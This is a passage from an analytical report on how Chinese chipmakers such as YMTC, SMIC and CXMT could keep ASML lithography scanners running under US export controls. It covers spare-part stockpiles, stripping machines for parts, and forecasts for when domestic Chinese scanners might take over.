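YMTC lost support from its American equipment suppliers in October 2022. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff within a week of the new US rules, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, confirmed that the company had "ceased shipments and support as required", Tech Wire Asia (2022) reported. In the preceding weeks, YMTC had tried to buy every machine and spare part it could. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* questioned whether YMTC could install or repair the machines without help. Its headline included the prediction "No More 3D NAND", referring to the type of flash memory YMTC makes.

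YMTC kept producing after the cutoff. It began working with Chinese toolmakers on replacements for worn parts in its Lam machines, including electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place during etching, according to the South China Morning Post. Two years after the cutoff, it was selling 232-layer memory that could compete with Samsung's and Micron's, TechNode (2024) reported. Chinese suppliers had taken over more of its production steps, though it still relied on ASML and Lam for key machines. By 2026, it was starting its largest expansion.

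SMIC also lost American engineers in October 2022, and ten months later its 7nm processor appeared in a Huawei phone, so its American machines evidently kept working well enough to make an advanced chip. Fujian Jinhua is the main counterexample, but its fab was new when the US blacklisted it, and getting a new fab to work is harder than keeping a working one running.

These cases don't show what would happen if ASML left China. In 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but its Dutch engineers and Japanese firms' engineers could still service many machines in China, according to Fortune. YMTC also had Chinese etching and deposition companies to turn to, but no Chinese company has comparable experience with immersion scanners. The mistaken prediction about YMTC is still a good reason to doubt that fabs would fail within a year, because people who made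 similar forecasts underestimated what a running fab could repair or replace.

### Spare parts and stripped machines

Fortune (2024) reported that by April 2024 the US government was pressing the Dutch to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China, so Chinese fabs have had more than two and a half years of warning in which to store parts. There is no reliable public count of the parts they hold.

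If all 343 scanners ran at the rate of a busy fab, their lasers would need between about 340 services a year, if all had the newest Cymer design, and 550, if all had the old 30-billion-pulse service interval. To run for three years without deliveries, the fabs would therefore need parts for 1,000 to 1,650 services. Building a stock that large would have taken years of extra orders, which the few laser makers would very likely have noticed. Chinese fabs may well have a year's supply of some parts, but they are much less likely to have three years' supply of all of them.

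Over about a year, fabs including SMIC's fitted grey-market components to ASML scanners to make the machines faster and more accurate, according to a Financial Times report described by Tom's Hardware. The fabs bought the components abroad, and outside engineers installed them, according to Fudzilla. ASML said it doesn't support upgrades beyond what the law allows. If outside engineers can improve a scanner, they can probably do many ordinary repairs, although the reports don't show how often the upgrades fail.

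Fabs can also strip one machine to repair others, and Nikkei Asia's source said they were already doing this with consumable parts. It works best for parts that seldom fail. If 20 of a fab's 100 scanners broke down in a year, each with a different fault, the fab could strip five of them to repair the other 15 and lose only 5 percent of its fleet. Stripping helps less with laser chambers, because every scanner wears them out and a stripped scanner supplies only one partly used laser.

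CXMT and YMTC could strip their stored machines for spares, because a scanner still in its crate has an unused laser and a full set of parts. But they couldn't then use the stripped machines to expand. If service stopped, the stored machines couldn't both provide three years of growth and keep the older ones running.

Executives quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* say Chinese companies sometimes buy foreign machines to study how the parts fit together. This could eventually lead to Chinese-made spare parts, but it also uses up machines. TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed report that an ASML scanner was damaged during such an attempt.

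### When Chinese scanners could take over

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, is leading production of the first Chinese immersion scanners, a source told Reuters (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). The plan is to make five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*).

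According to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, the Financial Times gave a higher figure in September, reporting that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai toolmaker, expected to make 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, so the two figures may be for the same programme. They could also cover different machines, since the 12 may not all be immersion scanners.

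Either number is too small to replace ASML's machines soon. If a Chinese scanner prints 100 wafers an hour and runs 40 percent of the time, half the speed and half the uptime assumed for ASML's, the 25 machines due by the end of 2027 would do the work of about six ASML scanners. It would take more than 350 such machines to match the roughly 89 NXT:1980is that China received in 2025 alone. Nobody has published the real speed of the Chinese machines, which need further testing, and a good one could do much better than assumed here.

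The replacement scanners also depend on foreign parts. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said such lenses were available second-hand in China. Many other components come from Japan, and late deliveries of components have held output in 2026 to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. A wider export ban could therefore slow the replacement scanners as well as the imported ones.

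Forecasts of when China will have enough good scanners differ by a decade, partly because they describe different achievements.

| Forecast | What China would achieve | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners | 2028 to 2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV scanners | by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial use of Chinese scanners for 7nm chips on a large scale | 2032 to 2038, most likely around 2035 |

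UBS expected volume production in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. UBS analysts studied patents and placed China's lithography programme roughly where ASML stood in 2004.

AI Futures Project instead measured how long the same progress took elsewhere. The industry took 30 years to go from its first experimental DUV machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was founded, gives 2032. ASML's first commercial DUV machine came 27 years before TSMC's 7nm chips. Adding 27 years to 2011, when the Chinese company made its first comparable machine, gives 2038. A separate comparison treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a scanner capable of 7nm eight years after that, and TSMC was using such scanners in production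 after 11 years. The same intervals give 2033 for a capable Chinese scanner and 2036 for its use in production.

China could go faster than ASML did, as noted in the forecast. China knows which designs worked, has hired former ASML staff and can take apart ASML's scanners. But its parts suppliers have less experience, and chipmakers have been reluctant to use Chinese machines. An executive told Nikkei Asia that a lithography machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment still didn't work properly after a year at one fab. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers, which should make them more willing to put up with such problems.

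UBS and AI Futures Project could both be right. Chinese firms might make dozens of scanners a year for 28nm chips by 2030 and still need several more years to make 7nm chips with them reliably. Fabs could still use the earlier Chinese machines for simpler layers and save ASML's scanners for the difficult ones.

### Comparing the stock with the forecasts

If sales had stopped in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported the stock, CXMT and YMTC's three-year supply of machines would have lasted until about September 2029. That date falls within UBS's range for when Chinese scanners could arrive in volume, so the supply might last until then or run out up to two years earlier. On AI Futures Project's dates, it would run out roughly three to nine years before the scanners arrive.

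Existing scanners would keep printing during any such gap as long as someone maintained them, and only expansion would stop. Charles Shi of Needham told Nikkei Asia that the stockpile of ASML tools had "clearly bought them time", which seems right if he meant time to keep expanding.

The comparison holds only if the two memory makers don't install their machines faster than planned. It also doesn't show how long SMIC or Hua Hong could keep growing. The forecasts for 7nm logic aren't an exact guide to when a Chinese scanner could print memory.

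The stock may also have grown since September. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML was still forecasting in October that China would provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales. That is around €9 billion by Sterling's figure. The 16 percent share that Potkin reported suggests that only about €2.9 billion of this came in the first half. If the forecast holds, ASML's revenue from China in the second half will be about twice that of the first, and some of the increase may come from machines that fabs will store.

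If foreign servicing also ended, Chinese fabs would need Chinese-made lasers sooner than complete Chinese scanners. Beijing RSLaser, the main Chinese maker, has a prototype laser for 90nm and 65nm machines. It fires 4,000 pulses a second, compared with 6,000 for Gigaphoton's older immersion laser. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source was easy, but making one run "very stably at such high power" was difficult. Until a Chinese company can do that, fabs without foreign servicing would have to keep their scanners running with stored, second-hand or smuggled laser parts.
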